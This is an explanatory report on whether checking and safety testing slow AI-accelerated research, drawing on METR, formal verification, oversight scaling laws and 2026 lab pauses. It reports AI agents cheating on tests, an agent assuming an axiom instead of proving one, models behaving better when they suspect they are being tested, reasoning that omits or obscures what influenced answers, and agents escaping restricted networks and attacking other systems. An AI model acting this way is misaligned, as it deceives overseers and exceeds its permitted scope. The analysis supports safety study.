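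Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

Checking may explain part of this gap, since somebody has to test the software before releasing it. But a team may also release on a fixed schedule, or use AI to write code that adds little value. Judging by the download figures, people also may not want much more software, which would limit output regardless of checking. That limit doesn't apply to an AI company improving its own research tools, because the company uses them itself.

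Research may need more judgement than software development does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. The study shows that the work wasn't good enough and that judging it took people who knew the subject well, but it doesn't show that checking was slow. If an agent could produce 100 such papers in a week, a laboratory would need experts to read all of them to find the few worth building on, unless a quicker check could rule out most of the others first.

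OpenAI's agents also still rely on people. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. The person intervening may be checking the work, answering a question or rescuing a stuck agent, and any of these can delay the research. If an agent needs an answer at midnight and its supervisor starts work at nine, the nine-hour wait makes a six-hour task take 15 hours.

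### Who decides whether something is an improvement

A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers sorts self-improving AI by who or what validates the improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change helps. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine who won, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a set of programming tests. In other systems, a second AI model or a person judges the work.

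The validator largely determines how fast a loop can run and how much its results are worth. A program can score thousands of chess games or coding tasks overnight, but a high score is informative only if the rules or tests capture what the developer wants. A person can notice that an agent has cheated or answered a question nobody cares about, but can review only a few results a day. Most AI research contains several such loops. An agent may try 500 changes to a training program and keep those that lower an error score. A researcher then spends a day deciding whether the best one justifies a larger experiment. If the agent were ten times faster, it would finish its trials sooner, but the researcher would still need a day to decide.

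*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) makes the cost of verification central to its account of the economy. As AI improves, the cost of automating a task falls quickly, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. This widens the gap between the work AI can do and the work people can afford to check.

Suppose AI does a task for $100 and a person checks it for $200. Checking makes up two-thirds of the $300 total. If the price of the AI's work falls to $1, checking makes up more than 99 per cent of the $201 total. Making the AI even cheaper could save at most another $1, so any larger saving would have to come from spending less on checking.

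Whether a company will check a result depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose an unchecked result has a 5 per cent chance of causing $6,000 of damage, and a $200 check would prevent it. The expected damage is $300, so the check is worth having. But if two-thirds of the damage falls on customers and the public, the company's own expected loss is only $100, and it saves money by skipping the check.

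These figures are invented, but they show why an expensive check need not slow anything down. Catalini and co-authors give a reason to expect verification to become the largest cost of many kinds of work, but it will slow AI research only where developers insist on it or can't make progress without it. Their argument also depends on people remaining the main verifiers. If AI can check work reliably, the costs of doing the work and checking it may fall together.

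### When the tests run out

METR's own measurements have run into a verification problem. Since 2025 it has estimated the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Testers give a model tasks of different lengths, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve to the results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

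This works well as long as many of the tasks are too hard for the model. If the model solves nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the longest tasks, and the testers have to extrapolate. METR's suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. If a suite has only five tasks in the range that matters, for example, one more success or failure changes the score there by 20 percentage points.

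METR can add longer tasks, but it has to know how long they take people. The best way to find out is to pay skilled people to do them, which is called baselining. If three people attempt each task at $50 an hour, the rate METR paid in its study of programmers, a one-hour task costs $150 to baseline and a 16-hour task costs $2,400. A task that takes a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, costs $24,000, so a set of 50 costs $1.2 million. Experts in AI research earn far more than $50 an hour, and some of them will fail or give up. Baselining a month-long task also takes a month, however much METR spends. If a new model arrives every two months, half the time before the next one has passed before anyone has tested it on the new tasks.

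Testers could have experts estimate how long a task would take, which is much cheaper, but then the measurement is only as accurate as the estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

How testers define success can affect a model's estimated time horizon even more than the number of tasks does. METR's estimate for one model was 11 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A model might cheat by finding the answers, for example, or by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The higher estimate is about 25 times the lower one, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

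Whether to count a cheat as a success or a failure depends on what the testers want to measure. If they want to know whether the model can do a month of honest work, they should not count it as a success. But counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. To find out, the testers have to notice the cheating, close the loophole and run the task again.

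### Which checks slow progress now

Routine measurement of performance does not seem to limit AI research at present. Where a program can score the result, developers can run many tests at once and use the results right away. Anthropic's models have improved faster on such tasks while its staff have come to use AI much more, which would be hard to explain if these checks were the slow step.

Expert judgement probably slows progress, although nobody has measured by how much. People still choose which experiments to run and decide whether a result means anything, and METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting them. The experience of Kirgis and co-authors suggests why companies can't yet leave this work to agents. The evidence that code review slows progress is weaker, because the flat rates reported by He and co-authors could mean either that reviewers are coping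 easily or that they are working harder to keep up.

Measuring the full abilities of the best models has become slow and expensive, but it does not slow the research. A developer can train the next model without knowing whether the last one's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, as long as simpler tests show that the new model is better. Anthropic finished its next models before the outside review was complete.

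This could change as AI takes on more of the research. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If agents start to propose and run whole projects, they will produce many more results that only an expert can judge, and the number of experts won't grow nearly as fast. Progress would then depend on whether developers wait for those experts, accept the results without expert review, or find a way for AI to judge the work.

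## Can AI systems do the checking?

If AI could judge research as well as it writes code, the shortage of human experts would matter much less. A developer could run as many AI checkers as it could afford, and the burden of verification would mostly be the cost of computing. AI is already close to this for some kinds of checking.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Suppose a password has 12 characters, each a random digit, capital letter or small letter. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, so a computer that tries a billion a second would need about 100,000 years to go through them all. It can check any one guess in a billionth of a second. Similarly, a mathematician may search for years for a proof that a colleague can check in a few days and a program in a few minutes.

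In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) notes that internet security depends on problems whose solutions are quick to check but practically impossible to find. He adds that an unreliable AI is still useful if checking its answers is much easier than producing them. For example, a model that is right only 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts, and an easy check will pick it out.

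In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei used this to predict which tasks AI will master. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, developers can run many checks at once, the results closely track quality, and the checks rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A model learns from scored attempts, so quick and accurate scores let it learn more per hour. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

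He also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Reading a program to judge whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, anyone can check a new program quickly. An AI developer can create such tests once and reuse them on every later model, at least until the models become too capable for them.

Wei's law may also apply to checking. A developer can plant faults in thousands of programs and reward a model for finding them, because the developer already knows where they are. This would train the model to find the faults that people know how to plant, and perhaps others like them.

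Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's examples include an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet that anyone can propose in a sentence but that would take years to test. One of his examples of an easy check is a website like Instagram. A layperson can quickly verify that it works in ordinary use, but couldn't tell whether it would reveal private messages to someone who sent it a carefully designed request. One success is enough to show that a password works, but showing that a system is safe requires ruling out failures in every situation it might meet, including any that an opponent creates on purpose.

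### The falling cost of formal proof

Formal verification can cover every situation at once. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A tool such as Lean then checks each step of the proof, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable and can be an AI.

Before AI could help, formally verifying software was extremely laborious. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the computer) with 8,700 lines of C code. Klein (2009) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and that the proof took about 20, of which about 11 went on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

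Changing a verified program also took a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification. It also cites a study of large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a statement ten times as long needs a proof 100 times as long. That growth is still much less steep than the exponential growth Turchin expects for testing.

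In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a kernel of similar size at 6,657 lines, in 102 days with the help of AI agents. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is 204 person-days, less than one person-year by most counts of working days. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, but nobody has to read them because a proof checker verifies them.

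The two projects aren't strictly comparable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use tools that didn't exist in 2009. Their proof covers the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor, whereas the seL4 team assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. But the seL4 team proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, which the xv6 proof doesn't yet show.

The agents also needed a lot of guidance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to them were about three times as long as the paper. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. One agent got stuck because of a kernel bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which means it assumed something instead of proving it. A proof checker accepts whatever follows from the axioms, so someone still has to check them,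 but the list of axioms is very short compared with 1.6 million lines.

Smaller programs now need almost no human help with the proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems about the solutions to 1,007 programming problems. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The hardest group of problems took about three and a half times as long as the easiest. The team works for the company that built the verification tool, so it has a reason to present the results well, but Lean checked every proof.

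Small models have improved very quickly at proving theorems. On ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50, at about $0.44 to $1.04 per proof.

Code for real use costs more to verify, though still little by earlier standards. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that produced about 5,100 theorems about encryption software, at an estimated few dollars per line of code. Klein cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a strict security certificate that gives less assurance than a proof. AI may also reduce the work of moving proofs between systems. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert with AI agents translated a verified C compiler and its proofs into Lean in about six weeks. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to coordinate the work,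 and gave technical direction only three times.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also do some of the research on making other models safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

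- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- showing social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in how someone measures success
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

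For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

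Chen and his co-authors warn that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and might have done far better if they could. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would on average be about eight points above the true value. That is much too small to explain a gap of 65 points, but it could matter if the gap were smaller.

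The test for side effects was also fairly weak. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues are more careful, reporting that all ten models scored lower at following instructions after training, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These models still passed, because a test with 200 prompts can't reliably distinguish a loss of that size from chance. Another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

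In another experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this works for more serious failures, each generation might align the next with little delay.

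The agents had a benchmark for every failure they worked on, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or rare failure may not have one. They also expect some failures to appear only after days of continuous work, so an agent that can now try hundreds of ideas would have time for only a few. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because capability work gets quicker feedback.

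### What should the proof say?

Even a correct proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may leave out something important. Klein admits that the seL4 proof doesn't guarantee that the kernel behaves as its users expect. The theorem proved about xv6 states that if someone types a command to print "hello world", the computer may reply only with "hello world" or one of a few error messages. A computer that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem too, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system and saw that it did print the words. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

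Writing a specification can be harder for an AI than proving that a program meets it. The problems in the VeriContest benchmark came with specifications that experts had reviewed. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write its own specifications from English descriptions, it succeeded on the first attempt only 48 per cent of the time, even though the problems were short puzzles with clear right answers.

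Nobody has a specification for a safe AI model. Suppose a developer wanted to prove that a model will never help anyone build a biological weapon. The specification would have to define "help" for every possible conversation. If it forbade all information about viruses, the model would be useless to doctors, but if it forbade only complete instructions, someone could ask for them in pieces. Whether a piece of information is dangerous also depends on who receives it and what they already know, which a proof about the model's code can't establish. Developers can prove narrower claims, such as that the software around a model never lets it open a certain file. These proofs are worth having, especially now that they take little work, but they don't show that the model has the right goals.

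### Work without an answer key

When no specification exists, someone has to judge the work, and even experts may misjudge open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are like this, and that human approval doesn't show that the results are correct. If a developer trains an AI on human approval, the AI learns to produce what people approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, ten sound studies might each show that a model is honest in one setting, and an AI might combine them into an argument that the model is honest everywhere.

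The paper describes two possible solutions. A developer could train the AI on tasks that are easy to check and hope that it works as carefully on the others, or break a hard question into smaller ones that people or weaker models can check. Neither method is yet reliable enough to settle whether AI systems can do the checking.

Some work takes a lot of time or resources to check, and some work nobody knows how to check. Repeating a month-long experiment is slow, but it will show whether the first result was right. There is no such test for a claim that a model would never turn against its makers. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over the first kind of work much sooner than the second.

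### When the checker has the same faults

Using one AI to check another works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one task in 100, and a checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checker's failures are independent of the model's, one task in 1,000 ends with an unnoticed mistake. Adding a second, equally good independent checker reduces this to one in 10,000.

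Now suppose that half of the model's mistakes come from a misconception that all the checkers share. They will never notice those, so with one checker the rate of unnoticed mistakes is:

0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, or about 1 in 180

With two checkers it is about 1 in 198, and with any number it stays above 1 in 200. The developer pays for each extra checker and gains almost nothing. Shared faults are likely because developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, and often use the same model as worker and checker. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs.

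Chen and his co-authors used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to look for cheating. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent, so a model can catch some faults in copies of itself. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. A checker that shared a model's bad goals might not report what it found. Using checkers from a different developer, or simple programs that test one thing, would make this less likely.

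### Can weaker models oversee stronger ones?

Even an honest checker may be less capable than the system it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the overseer's rating in a game is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is:

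1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

At equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9 per cent of the time.

A model's rating in a game differs from its general rating, for which Engels and colleagues used a public website where people compare models' answers. They plotted one rating against the other and fitted lines for overseers and their opponents. With these lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 general points above the first trusted overseer:

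| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is much worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

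These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, a method Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If four checks each have a 90 per cent chance of success, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of success for each game with the best number of steps.

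Some of the results favour the overseers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to write a malicious program that worked, but no better at hiding its purpose. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight where extra capability helps the overseer most.

The percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. They come from lines fitted to results from simple games, and nobody tested a whole chain of overseers. The models behaved badly because they were instructed to, and they are now well behind the best models. A real developer could also give the checker more time, better tools and access to the other model's internal workings.

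Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk builds up over repeated rounds. If each round of oversight has a chance p of failing in a way that nobody can reverse, and a round takes place every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is:

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10 per cent and a new round starts every six months, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 39 months. If self-improvement shortens the rounds to one month, this takes less than seven months. Shorter rounds therefore require more reliable checks to keep the same level of safety per year.

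### Why a passed test can mislead

All these methods depend on seeing how a model really behaves, and two developments make that harder. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and co-authors gave models 1,000 records of AI use and asked them which came from tests (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then.

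Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what a model does, and there is evidence that it can. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

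By the rule of three, if a model passes 3,000 typical tests without a failure, the tester can exclude failure rates above one in 1,000. Suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and behaves better in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves in real use, and from those the tester can only exclude failure rates above one in 100. To exclude rates above one in 1,000 again, the tester needs ten times as many tests, or more realistic ones.

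The other development concerns models' written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in words before they answer, and a checker can read those words for signs of bad intentions. This is one of the easiest ways to check a model, but the words may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A checker who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed most of them. The written reasoning probably reveals more when a task is so hard that the model has to work out its plan in writing.

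The reasoning may also get harder to read. Developers often reward a model for a correct answer regardless of how its reasoning is worded, so the reasoning can drift into shorthand that people don't understand. OpenAI and Apollo Research found passages in o3's reasoning that used ordinary words in such odd ways that the researchers could not be sure what the model meant. If this gets worse, checkers will learn less from finding no bad intentions in a model's reasoning, because the intentions may be there in a form nobody can read.

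Tests can also fail simply because they don't include the right situation. After its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets, but it still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

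### Cost against difficulty

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems improve themselves most where the check is most reliable, as with formal proofs, and least where a model judges its own work. Optimists can argue that if AI makes more kinds of work reliably checkable, both self-improvement and safety testing could speed up. Sceptics can answer that the same pattern favours capability over safety, because a model's code is much easier to score than its intentions.

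The two sides disagree mainly about whether checking gets easier faster than the need for it grows, so each can accept the other's evidence. Suppose each generation of AI needs ten times as many checks as the last. If the effort per trustworthy check falls to a twentieth each time, the total effort halves with every generation and is about a thousandth of the original after ten. If the effort per check falls only to a fifth, the total doubles each time and is about a thousand times the original after ten generations. For proofs with a given specification, the effort required has recently fallen very fast. For judgements about a model's goals, nobody has measured the rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could until they know which checks to trust.

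## Do safety tests delay frontier AI in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 because they weren't confident it was safe. The delays affected different stages of development. Delaying training directly holds up the next model. Delaying internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, takes a tool away from the researchers building the next model. Delaying public release slows research much less, because staff can keep using the model while customers wait.

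| Dates in 2026 | What the company held back | Stage affected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 July | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | Training | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest training run | Training | Up to 39 days |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Training | Several weeks |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Training, internal use and release | 27 days from first warning to first release |
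| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's most capable models | Training and internal use | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Shelved |

### The pauses at OpenAI

The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. *Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, says that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July and restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing by mid-August, while the largest runs were still on hold.

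OpenAI used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, test them with simulated attacks, and extend its monitoring. Engineers reviewed each item of research work to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

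OpenAI also withdrew a model from its own researchers. One of the models in the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. A rule requiring safety tests only before public release would not have applied to this model.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A capability test can therefore delay research under this policy only if it puts the model at the Critical level.

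On 7 August OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It restricted work on Astra to more secure research systems and paused any work that didn't yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its safety framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

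Further tests confirmed the warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards good enough for release, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release began on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Outsiders didn't know when OpenAI had planned to release Astra, so it is unclear how long the release was delayed.

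OpenAI released Astra without a perfect safety test result. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring systems to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse. These systems also make mistakes, and the company warned customers that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so users bear some of the burden of checking Astra after its release.

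The September pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

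During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found flaws in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, but it now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has better safeguards. The checking took days but used a vast amount of computing power, which fits the expectation that AI checkers can shorten a long delay but add large computing costs.

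Outsiders had less influence on the timing. OpenAI had already been training again for three weeks when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported their findings on 22 October. In a review earlier in the year, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

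OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision delayed only the public release of a new flagship, and by at most about seven weeks, because OpenAI released a different one in mid-November.

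OpenAI lost more training time to security incidents than to safety tests. It stopped training in July and September because its agents had escaped from restricted environments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a safety test at the time. Test results led the company to restrict Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses after incidents still added to the verification burden, because OpenAI used the time to look for faults, repair them and test the repairs.

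### What happened to the research

The two general training pauses add up to about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. That is about a third of the period, but only about 7% of a year. If a developer's research ran twice as fast as before but lost 25 days a year, it would still run 2 × 340/365, or about 1.86, times as fast.

Even that calculation may overstate the loss, because researchers can do other work during a pause. OpenAI reported that in the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Its use for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

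These figures are enough to work out how much the total changed. Suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing power:

- They lost 59.2 units.
- Other models gained 85 per cent of that, or about 50.3 units.
- Those 50.3 units were a rise of 17.2 per cent, so the other models had been using about 293 units.
- The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or by roughly 2 per cent.

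The August restrictions more than halved the computing power for one kind of model but barely changed the total. OpenAI concludes that computing power shifts to other uses when new controls are introduced. During the July shutdown, by contrast, reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Most of the computing power that Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went toward testing the safety and security improvements.

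Computing power is also only a rough measure of progress. An experiment on an older model may teach researchers less about the next one, and some questions can't be studied without the most capable model. But OpenAI's researchers were not short of work in August 2026, when the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had more computing power than in 2025, so the count may reflect its hardware more than the effect of the pause.

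Monitoring is a smaller but permanent burden. OpenAI estimates that checking what its models do takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being checked. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company can therefore do only about 83 per cent (1/1.2) as much of that activity. This is an example of a safety tax, the extra resources or time needed to build an AI safely rather than as fast as possible. The monitoring runs alongside the work, so it causes a delay only when it raises an alarm. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false.

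Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the software and tasks in which a model trains) for several weeks. Halting the evaluations prevented further accidents during testing, but it also reduced testing while it lasted and did not protect anyone from a dangerous new model.

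Anthropic kept producing models throughout this period. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment covers three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The average gap between them was therefore at most about two months.

These dates rule out a complete halt, but not a slowdown. Without the pause, the models might have finished earlier or turned out better. Anthropic may also have trained them at the same time, in which case finishing three models doesn't mean completing three rounds of the loop. To measure the delay, an outsider would need the company's original schedule or a record of what its researchers did instead, like the one OpenAI published for a single week.

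The three models are better evidence about delays to release than about delays to research. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration and the productivity gains that METR describes to unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use such models to build the next ones without waiting for the tests that precede a public launch. Delaying a release therefore doesn't stop staff from using the model in research, though it may reduce the revenue that pays for later research.

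Keeping models unreleased also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the pace of progress. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they had jumped once and otherwise improved at the same rate as before. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A long release test might therefore make progress look slow to the public while research inside the company speeds up.

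### When testing gives way

Developers have also shortened their tests or weakened their promises. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts can be true. Automated tests running in parallel take far less time, but they don't help people think of new ways a model could fail, and they miss failures that are slow to appear. The months OpenAI saved may have included slow but useful work as well as waiting.

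In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, Axios reports. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's argument for the change concerns a developer that stops alone while its rivals continue. Even without the promise, Anthropic paused some training environments that summer.

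A developer may also go ahead with weak evidence of safety. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In the review that criticised the company's staff survey, METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

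METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released the model. METR's own evaluations had found limits to what the model could do, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. METR thought Anthropic had made the right judgement, but the model was in use before the evidence was good enough to show this. METR expected the company to revise the report in response.

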